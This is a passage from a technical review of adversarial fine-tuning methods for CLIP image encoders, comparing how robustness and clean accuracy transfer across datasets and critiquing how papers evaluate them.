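Adding class names to FARE's loss raised robustness by less than a point, and using full captions raised it by another 2.5 points. The larger captioning model did better than the smaller one, probably because it wrote longer descriptions, according to the paper.

The finer conclusions about language are doubtful. The paper argues that adjectives and adverbs matter, since removing them lowered the score by 1.5 points. But the nouns-only captions also have no adjectives or adverbs, and they lowered it by only 0.2 points. Differences of about a point may be variation between training runs. The paper also reports that removing nouns raised robust accuracy on textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, and suggests that this is because texture names are often adjectives. All of QT-AFT's scores on that dataset match multiples of 1/96 after rounding,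 so the increase may amount to six images.

With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy over 12 datasets was 24.7%, slightly below FARE's 25.5%, though its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Without PCAM, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides, QT-AFT's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher than FARE's. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, as it would if it gave every slide the same answer. Captions may therefore help a larger encoder a little, but the improvement is much less clear than for ViT-B/16.

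SAFT, the method in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, also improves the text by using refined descriptions of the images. Both methods depend on the quality of the descriptions, because an error in the text becomes part of the training target.

### Web images with their own text: AdvFLYP

Captions add detail about ImageNet's photographs but no new subjects. AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, replaces ImageNet with image-text pairs from the web. It fine-tunes CLIP on these pairs using the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining, which averages QT-AFT's caption term with its text-to-image counterpart.

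A varied web collection is more likely than ImageNet to include specialised subjects such as satellite images, so training on it can limit the damage to the model's performance on them. But web text often says little about what the picture shows. A short run also uses far smaller batches than CLIP's pretraining, so each image is compared with fewer wrong texts.

In the PMG-AFT experiments, training on CIFAR-100 instead of TinyImageNet lowered average robust accuracy from 32.0% to 26.1% for PMG-AFT and from 27.0% to 21.4% for TeCoA. Changing the dataset therefore made slightly more difference than changing the method. CIFAR-100's images are only 32 pixels wide, so the drop could come from their low resolution as much as from their subjects.

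PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR, AGFT, LAAT, TIMA and QT-AFT all used ImageNet or TinyImageNet in their main CLIP-scale experiments, and differ mainly in their targets:

| Recipe | The attack moves the image away from | The update moves it towards | Additional terms | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Correct class name | Correct class name | None | ImageNet |
| FARE | Original embedding of the clean image | The same embedding | None | ImageNet, without labels |
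| PMG-AFT | Correct class name | Correct class name | Original CLIP's answer on the attacked image; new encoder's answer on the clean image | TinyImageNet |
| TGA-ZSR | Correct class name | Correct class name | Original attention map, for the attacked and the clean image | TinyImageNet |
| AGFT | Original CLIP's softened probabilities for the clean image | The same probabilities | None | ImageNet, with class names but no labels |
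| LAAT | Correct class name, after spreading | The same name | Similarity between clean and attacked embeddings | ImageNet |
| TIMA | Correct class name | Correct class name, with a margin | Spreading of the names; original answers on clean images | TinyImageNet |
| QT-AFT | Original embedding and the image's caption | The same embedding and caption | None | ImageNet, with generated captions |

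## How far robustness carries over to unseen datasets

All of these recipes fine-tune an encoder on one collection of images to make it resist attacks on others. How well this works depends heavily on the dataset. The reported numbers also depend on how researchers run the test, sometimes more than on the recipe.

### Two measures of transfer

Two measures describe how well robustness transfers to a dataset not used in fine-tuning. The first is the encoder's robust accuracy on that dataset at radius ε, R(ε), where R(0) is its clean accuracy. The second is the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack, R(ε) / R(0).

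Robust accuracy and the share of clean accuracy that survives an attack can rank encoders differently. Suppose one encoder classifies 90% of clean images and 45% of attacked images correctly, and another manages 50% and 40%. The second keeps 80% of its clean accuracy and the first only 50%, but the first still classifies more attacked images correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore the better guide to which encoder to use. The surviving share helps explain a low robust accuracy, which may come from the attack or from low accuracy on clean images.

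### TeCoA and FARE on 13 unseen datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues tested four ViT-L/14 encoders with the two APGD attacks, on 1,000 images from each dataset. The last two columns show each average robust accuracy divided by the average clean accuracy.

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, 2/255 (%) | ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | Unseen, 2/255 (%) | Unseen, 4/255 (%) | Share surviving 2/255 | Share surviving 4/255 |
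|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 73% | 45% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 64% | 31% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 78% | 59% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 75% | 53% |

The original CLIP scored 0.0% on average at both radii, so a lot of robustness carries over to the unseen datasets, but TeCoA's ImageNet advantage over FARE does not. When both are trained and tested at 2/255, TeCoA leads FARE by 16.2 points on ImageNet and by only 0.5 on the unseen datasets. At 4/255, it leads by 11.0 points on ImageNet but trails by 0.5 on the unseen datasets. Learning from ImageNet's labels evidently improves robustness on ImageNet but does little for it elsewhere.

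TeCoA keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack because its clean accuracy is lower to begin with. When both models are trained and tested at 4/255, FARE starts 6.9 points higher but loses 28.7 points under attack, while TeCoA loses 22.3, so FARE ends up only about 0.5 points ahead.

With 1,000 images per dataset, an average over 13 datasets has a standard error of about 0.4 points from sampling alone, before counting any variation between training runs. The half-point gaps are therefore effectively ties. FARE's 3.6-point lead over TeCoA when both are trained at 4/255 and tested at 2/255 is too large to be sampling error, and so is TeCoA's 6.5-point lead when both are trained at 2/255 and tested at 4/255.

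### Everyday objects, car models and satellite pictures

An average over 13 datasets hides enormous differences between them. These are the results for FARE trained at 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) | Share surviving 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 96.0 | 89.6 | 74.4 | 78% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 84.7 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 76% |
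| Stanford Cars (car models) | 63.8 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 20% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 22.0 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 12% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 18.3 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 61% |

Out of 1,000 car photographs, this encoder would correctly classify about 638 without an attack, 300 under an attack at 2/255 and 127 at 4/255. The stronger attack therefore succeeds on about 80% of the cars that the encoder would otherwise get right, compared with 22% of such images on STL-10.

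Stanford Cars images are probably harder to protect than STL-10 images because their classes are so similar. STL-10 has ten classes, such as ships and horses, while Stanford Cars has 196 makes and models. An attacker only has to make the classifier mistake one saloon for another, and the visible difference between them may be the shape of a headlight.

The fine-tuning images matter too. AdvFLYP fine-tunes on web images paired with their own text. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, a ViT-B/32 encoder trained with the basic version of AdvFLYP at 1/255 scored 22.5% on cars under AutoAttack at the same radius, compared with 11.8% for TeCoA trained on ImageNet. It also kept 50% of its clean accuracy on cars, compared with 35% for TeCoA. Web pages name many car models, which ImageNet mostly doesn't. But AdvFLYP changes the loss as well as the images, so the gain can't all be attributed to the data.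 On EuroSAT, AdvFLYP did worse than TeCoA, scoring 4.7% compared with 13.1%.

EuroSAT also shows that the share of clean accuracy kept under attack can be misleading. FARE keeps 61%, but its accuracy on clean images is not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, and its accuracy under attack is close to that level.

STL-10's high score may be partly due to how it was tested. Schlarmann's team attacked STL-10 and the two CIFAR datasets at their original resolution, and the others at 224 by 224 pixels. At its original resolution, an STL-10 image has 27,648 colour values for the attacker to change instead of 150,528, and the attacker can't add detail finer than the original pixels. Caltech101 was attacked at 224 by 224 and kept nearly the same share, so the lower resolution can't be the main reason everyday objects do well.

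Robustness doesn't always carry over to a new dataset, even when its classes are the same as those used in training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compared PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, with the full version of AdvFLYP. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT led on ImageNet by 39.4% to 31.2%. AdvFLYP was slightly ahead on four other datasets that share ImageNet's classes. It scored 42.5% against 41.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and 10.7% against 9.6% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and places. PMG-AFT's lead on ImageNet therefore depended on the style of the pictures as well as on the class names.

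### PCAM and scores at chance level

The PCAM task is to detect whether a tissue slide contains a tumour. The two classes are about equal in size, so an encoder that gives every slide the same answer scores about 50%. No attack can lower that score because the answer never changes, so the encoder would keep 100% of its clean accuracy at any radius even though it would be useless for diagnosis.

FARE trained at 4/255 seems to be doing almost exactly this. It scores 50.0% on clean slides and 50.2% under attack. The second score is slightly higher because Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole dataset but robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000. TeCoA also scores 50.0% on clean slides but falls to 44.0% under attack at 4/255, so the attacker could still change some of its answers. Neither method had useful accuracy to preserve, since even the original CLIP scored only 52.0%.

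FARE's 6.2-point lead on PCAM still adds 0.48 points to its average over the 13 datasets, which is nearly all of its lead of about 0.5 points over TeCoA at 4/255. Without PCAM, FARE averages 30.98% and TeCoA 30.92%. Dropping EuroSAT as well, where both are near or below chance under attack, puts TeCoA ahead by 0.3 points. FARE's lead at 2/255 depends less on PCAM and is still 3.7 points without it.

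PCAM also gets an easier test. APGD's second loss requires more than two classes, so Schlarmann's team could only use the cross-entropy attack.

### A gain of 23.84 points

Results differ between papers by much more than PCAM can cause. Yu and colleagues reported an average robust accuracy over 16 datasets, at a radius of 1/255, of 42.09% for TGA-ZSR, their attention-map recipe, and 18.25% for FARE. TGA-ZSR therefore led FARE by 23.84 points, but it led TeCoA by only 14, which puts FARE about 10 points behind TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues found FARE and TeCoA level at the same radius, using the same size of encoder.

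Part of the gain comes from a weak FARE baseline. In Yu's tests, FARE was 9.8 points behind TeCoA, compared with 0.2 in Schlarmann's. Yu's team fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and used two attack steps per image, while Schlarmann's team used ImageNet and ten steps. The short attack is a more likely cause than the smaller dataset, because *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained both methods on ImageNet with two-step attacks and still found FARE 11.2 points behind under AutoAttack. At the start of training, FARE's loss has no gradient at the clean image, so two steps may not be enough to find a damaging change. But the teams also used different optimizers or learning rates, and none of these experiments varies only the number of steps.

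The choice of datasets matters less. Yu's average includes Tiny-ImageNet, whose labels were used to train TGA-ZSR but not FARE, and PCAM, where TGA-ZSR scored 47.8% and FARE 10.2%. Without these two datasets, the gap between the methods is still 21.7 points.

The test attack matters far more. Yu and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD, but each step moved pixel values by 1/255, the full attack radius, so the attack couldn't make fine adjustments however long it ran. Undefended CLIP kept 26.1% accuracy on STL-10 under this attack and 0.03% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR's lead over FARE fell to 11.1 points, and its lead over TeCoA fell to 4.3.

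The TGA-ZSR encoder in that test had different loss weights. FARE may have changed too, because its average rose from 18.3% under PGD to 19.8% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test.

A larger radius shrinks the gain further. Yu and colleagues also published averages over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Removing the 1/255 results gives averages over the two larger radii of about 9.6% for TGA-ZSR, 3.7% for FARE and 12.7% for PMG-AFT. At these radii, TGA-ZSR leads FARE by about 6 points but trails PMG-AFT by about 3, although it beat PMG-AFT by 9.6 points at 1/255. This calculation assumes that the researchers used the same PGD attack throughout. The paper's description is unclear, but no dataset's average contradicts the assumption.

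### Independent tests of TGA-ZSR

Two later papers retested the method. The table gives average robust accuracy on unseen datasets at 1/255, with Tiny-ImageNet left out of Yu's figures to make them more comparable.

| Tested by | Fine-tuning images | TGA-ZSR, PGD (%) | TGA-ZSR, AutoAttack (%) | FARE, PGD (%) | FARE, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 40.6 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
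| *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* | Tiny-ImageNet | 31.5 | 28.9 | 17.9 | Not reported |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | ImageNet | 37.9 | 0.07 | 21.9 | 21.0 |

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* used the same 15 unseen datasets as Yu's team. Its AutoAttack result for TGA-ZSR is within a point of theirs, but its PGD result is 9 points lower. Its FARE figures are identical to Yu's on every dataset, so they are almost certainly copied and don't count as a second measurement.

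In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, TGA-ZSR's score drops from 37.9% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack, and FARE goes from 16 points behind it to 21 points ahead. The most likely explanation is that this encoder used the original loss weights, which Yu's team had changed before running AutoAttack. The encoder also scored 38.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, almost the same as under PGD. Yu's team also reported a high Carlini–Wagner score with the original weights, which now looks like poor evidence of robustness. TGA-ZSR did hold up under AutoAttack in Cui and colleagues' tests, but its results are clearly fragile, and a PGD score alone isn't enough to distinguish a robust version from a broken one.

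The other methods in that paper had much smaller drops between PGD and AutoAttack. TeCoA fell by 1.6 points, PMG-AFT by 2.0 and FARE by 1.0. Weak attacks can therefore inflate one method's score more than others'.

SAFT, the recipe in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. Its lead over TGA-ZSR likewise shrinks, from 3.9 points under 100-step PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack. SAFT's average under PGD had a standard deviation of about one point over three runs, so the 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

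### The effect of the fine-tuning dataset

The same recipe can gain a lot from a larger training set. Yu's team and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* have 13 unseen datasets in common, and both used ViT-B/32, two-step training attacks and AutoAttack at 1/255. On those 13 datasets, the averages are:

| Recipe | Fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Fine-tuned on ImageNet (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
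| TeCoA | 25.1 | 34.4 | +9.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 29.3 | 36.3 | +7.0 |
| FARE | 20.4 | 22.5 | +2.1 |

TeCoA has five times as many class names to learn from when it is trained on ImageNet. It gained most on Oxford Pets, from 34.8% to 60.0%, and ImageNet includes over 100 dog breeds. FARE, which doesn't use the class names, gained little. The two teams also trained for different lengths of time, which may explain some of the differences.

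Changing the training set can reverse the ranking of methods. In the SAFT paper, SAFT was the most robust method after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, and PMG-AFT was well behind. When the researchers instead fine-tuned every method on ImageNet for one epoch, PMG-AFT came first. A lead after training on Tiny-ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of a lead after training on ImageNet.

### Losses and prompts in the test

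An untargeted attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, while a targeted attack tries several wrong classes in turn, so it can succeed when pushing towards the closest one fails. Schlarmann and colleagues used the targeted version of APGD's second loss and pointed out that the original TeCoA experiments had used the weaker, untargeted one. This could inflate TeCoA's original scores relative to later ones, but none of these papers measured by how much.

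The prompts matter because they set the positions of the classes. Schlarmann's team averaged the embeddings of several prompt templates for each class, whereas *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes using a single sentence. An attacker who doesn't know the wording is at a disadvantage. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* attacked photographs of six kinds of animal using only the plain prompt, and every image's similarity to that prompt fell. Similarity to descriptions from a language model fell for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when parts of each image were compared with such descriptions.

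These percentages measure similarity to the correct class, not misclassification, and come from CLIP without a defence. They still suggest that attacking through one prompt and classifying with another would make an encoder look more robust than it is. The same paper compared SAFT with TGA-ZSR on three datasets using 13 prompt templates, and SAFT had the higher average with every template.

The undefended CLIP's score is a quick check on any robustness test. In *TIMA*'s main test, the original CLIP scored 8.4% at 1/255. *TIMA* reports that its method reached 11.7% at the same radius after training only on clean images, and calls this emergent robustness because TeCoA trained the same way scored 0.9%. Most of this apparent robustness was there before any fine-tuning, and a stronger attack would probably remove it.

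### Larger radii and other kinds of attack

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained its encoders at 1/255 and also tested some of them at larger radii. These are the AutoAttack averages over 14 unseen datasets:

| Recipe | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| AdvFLYP, basic | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP, full | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

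The full version adds loss terms that keep an attacked image's embedding and text probabilities close to those of the clean image and to those the original CLIP produces for the same attacked image. The probability terms provide most of the extra robustness at 1/255. By 4/255, all four encoders have lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, and the extra terms no longer help. Robustness to small perturbations carries over much better to new datasets than to larger perturbations.

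In Schlarmann's tests, the accuracy of a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 fell less steeply, from 38.2% to 26.6% and then 9.6%. The choice of datasets probably explains part of the difference. Schlarmann's set includes PCAM, where it is easy to keep an accuracy of 40% or more. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* instead includes Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, and where TeCoA scored only 2.6% even at 1/255. Swapping one for the other can change a 14-dataset average by about three points.

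An attack designed for a particular defence could find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. TGA-ZSR is an obvious candidate for such an attack because its results vary so much from one attack to another. Schlarmann's, Yu's and *Finetune Like You Pretrain*'s classification tests all limit the change to each pixel value, so other limits would also test something new. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, so an attacker could alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest alone. An encoder that withstands changes of up to 4/255 to every pixel value has not been trained against such concentrated changes.

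## How much clean accuracy is lost

Adversarial fine-tuning usually makes an encoder less accurate on ordinary images. In most uses, ordinary images far outnumber attacked ones, so even a small loss can outweigh the added robustness.

### Clean accuracy on 14 datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of their ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet and 13 unseen datasets:

| Dataset | Original CLIP (%) | FARE, 2/255 (%) | FARE, 4/255 (%) | TeCoA, 2/255 (%) | TeCoA, 4/255 (%) |
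|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
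| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| PCAM | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |

On the unseen datasets, FARE loses an average of 6.1 points when trained at 2/255 and 12.0 at 4/255. TeCoA loses 13.1 and 18.9. But TeCoA trained at 2/255 gains 5.3 points on ImageNet because it learns from ImageNet's labels, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would think fine-tuning had improved the encoder.

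The losses vary widely between datasets. With FARE at 2/255, accuracy rises slightly on Caltech101 but falls by 37.2 points on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Excluding EuroSAT would reduce FARE's average loss at this radius from 6.1 points to 3.3. TeCoA at 2/255 loses 36.5 points on EuroSAT and over 27 points on each of the cars and flowers datasets, which have fine-grained classes.

EuroSAT is a poor measure of what an encoder has forgotten, though. When Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to its images, the original ViT-B/32's accuracy rose from 42.6% to 53.2%. So CLIP's accuracy on this dataset probably depends on fairly accidental details, which almost any change to the weights could disturb.

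### Three causes

Clean accuracy could fall because robustness inherently trades off against it, because training on narrow data degrades what the encoder learned about other subjects, or because the training target distorts the embedding.

The effect of the target is the easiest to measure because FARE and TeCoA used the same images, radius and schedule. TeCoA's average on the unseen datasets is 7.0 points lower than FARE's at 2/255 and 6.9 points lower at 4/255. For ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255, the gap is 7.4 points. TeCoA's target therefore seems to lower clean accuracy by about 7 points more than FARE's, regardless of the radius.

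How far the clean embeddings move doesn't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet images, the average squared distance from CLIP's embeddings is about five times as large for TeCoA trained at 2/255 as for FARE trained at 4/255, yet their clean accuracy on unseen datasets is similar, at 60.0% for TeCoA and 61.1% for FARE. Some movements of the embedding evidently reduce accuracy much more than others of the same size.

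Fine-tuning without attacks is a useful control for the effect of narrow data. When Xing's team did this on Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32's average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. TeCoA on the same data lowered it to 40.3%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for just over a quarter of TeCoA's loss in this experiment. The share varies a lot between datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 19 points on photographs of food but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-10, where TeCoA lowered it by 20.5.

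A larger training set reduces the loss considerably. Xing is also the first author of *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which trained the same recipes on ImageNet. Both papers used ViT-B/32 and two-step attacks at 1/255, and they have 14 test datasets in common:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy after Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Clean accuracy after ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 62.3 | 62.0 |
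| TeCoA | 39.9 | 51.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.2 | 54.3 |
| FARE | 51.1 | 59.5 |

Each recipe loses less than half as much clean accuracy with ImageNet as with Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet covers fewer subjects, but its pictures are also much smaller, so the range of subjects may not be the only cause. The FARE run on Tiny-ImageNet is also suspect, because it raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet itself from 57.6% to 73.6%. FARE uses no labels and only trains the model to match the original encoder, so this gain is hard to explain.

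Replacing ImageNet with web images preserves a little more clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* applied CLIP's contrastive loss to attacked ImageNet images paired with their class names, and the encoder averaged 51.7% clean accuracy. With web images and their own text, it averaged 54.3%, still 7.8 points below the original CLIP.

We can estimate how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness itself by changing only the attack radius and keeping the same images and target. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points for FARE and 5.8 for TeCoA. The estimate is imperfect because a stronger attack may also move the weights further and cause more forgetting.

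Results on hard photographs also suggest that some of the loss doesn't depend on the training data. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models misclassify, the original ViT-B/32 scored 29.7%, compared with 12.3% for PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet and 13.3% for the full version of AdvFLYP trained on web images. On ObjectNet, the two fine-tuned encoders lost 11.8 and 10.9 points, respectively.

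Clean accuracy may fall because a robust encoder has to be insensitive to small details, some of which are useful. Xing and colleagues measured how far embeddings move when random noise is added to clean images, and found that adversarial fine-tuning reduces this movement by orders of magnitude. They interpret this as a loss of expressive power. But a perfect robust encoder would also be insensitive to random noise, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the encoder has lost anything useful.

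### Choosing the radius and the learning rate

The training radius is the most direct way to control the trade-off. With FARE on ViT-L/14, training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points and raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 11.9 points. If every mistake is equally bad, the larger radius is better only when more than about a third of the images are attacked at 4/255. Against attacks at 2/255, it raises robust accuracy by only 2.8 points, so more than about two thirds of the images would have to be attacked. A mistake that an attacker has chosen may do much more harm than an ordinary one, which would favour the larger radius.

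The learning rate has a similar effect. Schlarmann and colleagues tried two values for FARE on ViT-B/32 at a radius of 4/255:

| Accuracy (%) | Original CLIP | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 62.2 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| 13 unseen datasets, clean | 64.1 | 48.6 | 44.4 |
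| 13 unseen datasets, attacked at 2/255 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| 13 unseen datasets, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 23.8 |

The higher learning rate is better on ImageNet by every measure. On unseen datasets, it loses 4.2 points of clean accuracy and gains at most 1.9 points of robustness. Anyone tuning the rate on ImageNet alone would therefore pick the worse value for zero-shot use, and the same could easily happen with other settings.

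### Pulling the encoder back

Extra loss terms can hold the encoder closer to its original behaviour. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested the probability and embedding terms from the full version of AdvFLYP separately, and also added them to TeCoA. The averages over 14 unseen datasets were:

| Added terms | TeCoA, clean (%) | TeCoA, attacked at 1/255 (%) | AdvFLYP, clean (%) | AdvFLYP, attacked at 1/255 (%) |
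|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 32.2 | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Probabilities | 54.3 | 33.9 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Embeddings | 52.3 | 32.9 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Both | 54.2 | 33.9 | 55.8 | 37.7 |

TeCoA's clean accuracy benefits more from the probability terms, and AdvFLYP's benefits more from the embedding terms. According to the paper, attacks on noisy web pairs distort the embeddings, so AdvFLYP gains more from limiting how much they change. The embedding terms added 3.2 points of clean accuracy to AdvFLYP without reducing its robustness, so the basic recipe was losing more clean accuracy than its robustness required.

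In AdvFLYP, training the text encoder along with the vision encoder lowered clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8% and also reduced robustness. Larger batches improved clean accuracy but made the encoder less robust, possibly because the attack is harder to optimize over a large batch. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to a million web pairs raised clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7%.

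### Confidence after fine-tuning

Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The original CLIP can be badly miscalibrated under attack. In the cat example from the background section, it gave "cat" a probability of 99.3% before the attack and the wrong answer, "dog", about 98% afterwards.

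Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks can raise CLIP's confidence above its level on the clean image. One likely reason is that the attack's loss keeps rising as the wrong class's score moves further above the correct one's, so the attack continues after the classification has changed.

Their recipe, UCAT (uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning), uses information that the softmax throws away. If every similarity falls by the same amount, the class probabilities stay the same, although the image now matches all the descriptions less well. UCAT therefore turns each similarity into an amount of evidence for the class:

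αₖ = exp((cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) + 1) / 0.07)

These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Each class's expected probability is its share of the total evidence. If all the similarities fall by 0.05, the shares don't change but the total drops by about half. UCAT trains the encoder to keep the whole distribution aligned under attack, instead of only pulling the image towards the correct class name.

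With K classes and total evidence α₀, the part of the uncertainty due to lack of evidence is K / (α₀ + K). For the clean cat photograph with three classes, α₀ is about 126 million, so this uncertainty is practically zero. CLIP's usual similarities always give a huge α₀ at this setting. The measure can rank images by their evidence, but its value can't be read as a probability of error.

Lu and colleagues report that UCAT improves calibration while preserving clean accuracy and achieving competitive robustness. The fine-tuned encoder is also less certain about clean images than the original CLIP. That is reasonable if it makes more mistakes on them, but it is well calibrated only if its uncertainty matches its actual error rate.

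Changing the softmax factor s after fine-tuning can fix part of the problem. It makes every prediction more or less confident without changing which class comes first, so it doesn't affect accuracy. This would be useful for a recipe such as AGFT, which narrows the gaps between similarities and so lowers confidence. With s = 100 and only two classes, a gap of 0.05 gives the leading class 99.3%, while a gap of 0.02 gives it 88%. But a single value of s can't calibrate predictions on both clean and attacked images if the encoder is more confident on the attacked ones.

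### Leaving the weights alone

All of these losses come from changing the encoder, which Xing and colleagues argue is often unnecessary. Their test-time counterattack keeps CLIP's weights and alters each incoming image instead:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length.
2. If it moves by at least 20%, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
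3. Otherwise, use PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, giving later steps more weight, and classify the result.

The first two steps rely on false stability, the researchers' term for their finding that small random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little. Their explanation is that the attack has already followed the directions to which the embedding responds most strongly, and random noise mostly points in other directions. The counterattack doesn't require the correct class label, because it only has to move the embedding away from where the attacker put it.

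Their tests used ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD, with these averages over 16 datasets:

| Defence | Clean (%) | Attacked at 1/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 35.6 | Not reported | 10.0 |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| Averaging nine flipped and cropped views | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
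| Counterattack, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | Not reported |
| Counterattack, five steps | 56.0 | Not reported | 20.6 |

This comparison overstates the counterattack's large advantage over fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned encoders were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which reduces clean accuracy much more than training on ImageNet does. The counterattack's average loss is small, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. Noise alone improved accuracy on EuroSAT by more than 10 points, offsetting some of the losses on other datasets. Countering stronger attacks takes more steps, but the user doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be.

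The defence also needs extra computation for every image. A two-step counterattack takes two forward-backward passes, so about 14 million counterattacks use as many passes as FARE's entire fine-tuning run. This might be acceptable for a service that handles few images, but for a busy one, fine-tuning would soon take less computation overall.

Combining the two approaches by adding the counterattack to the FARE encoder raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. TeCoA's robust accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, probably because its embeddings respond less to small changes in the image, so the counterattack has less effect.

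The attacker in all these tests knew the model but not the defence. Simply averaging nine views of the picture recovered 33.3% accuracy, so the attacks were evidently fragile when the user processed the image in a way the attacker hadn't planned for. An informed attacker would include the defence in the attack. With c(z) for the change that the counterattack makes to an image z, the attacker looks for a z within the radius that maximizes

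L(φ(z + c(z)), y)

Xing and colleagues propose approximating c(z) with a single gradient step, which would let PGD optimize the whole expression. They report no accuracy under such an attack, although they note that adaptive attacks have bypassed test-time defences for other models. The 39.2% was therefore measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so it isn't directly comparable to the robust accuracy of a fine-tuned encoder whose attacker has full knowledge of it.

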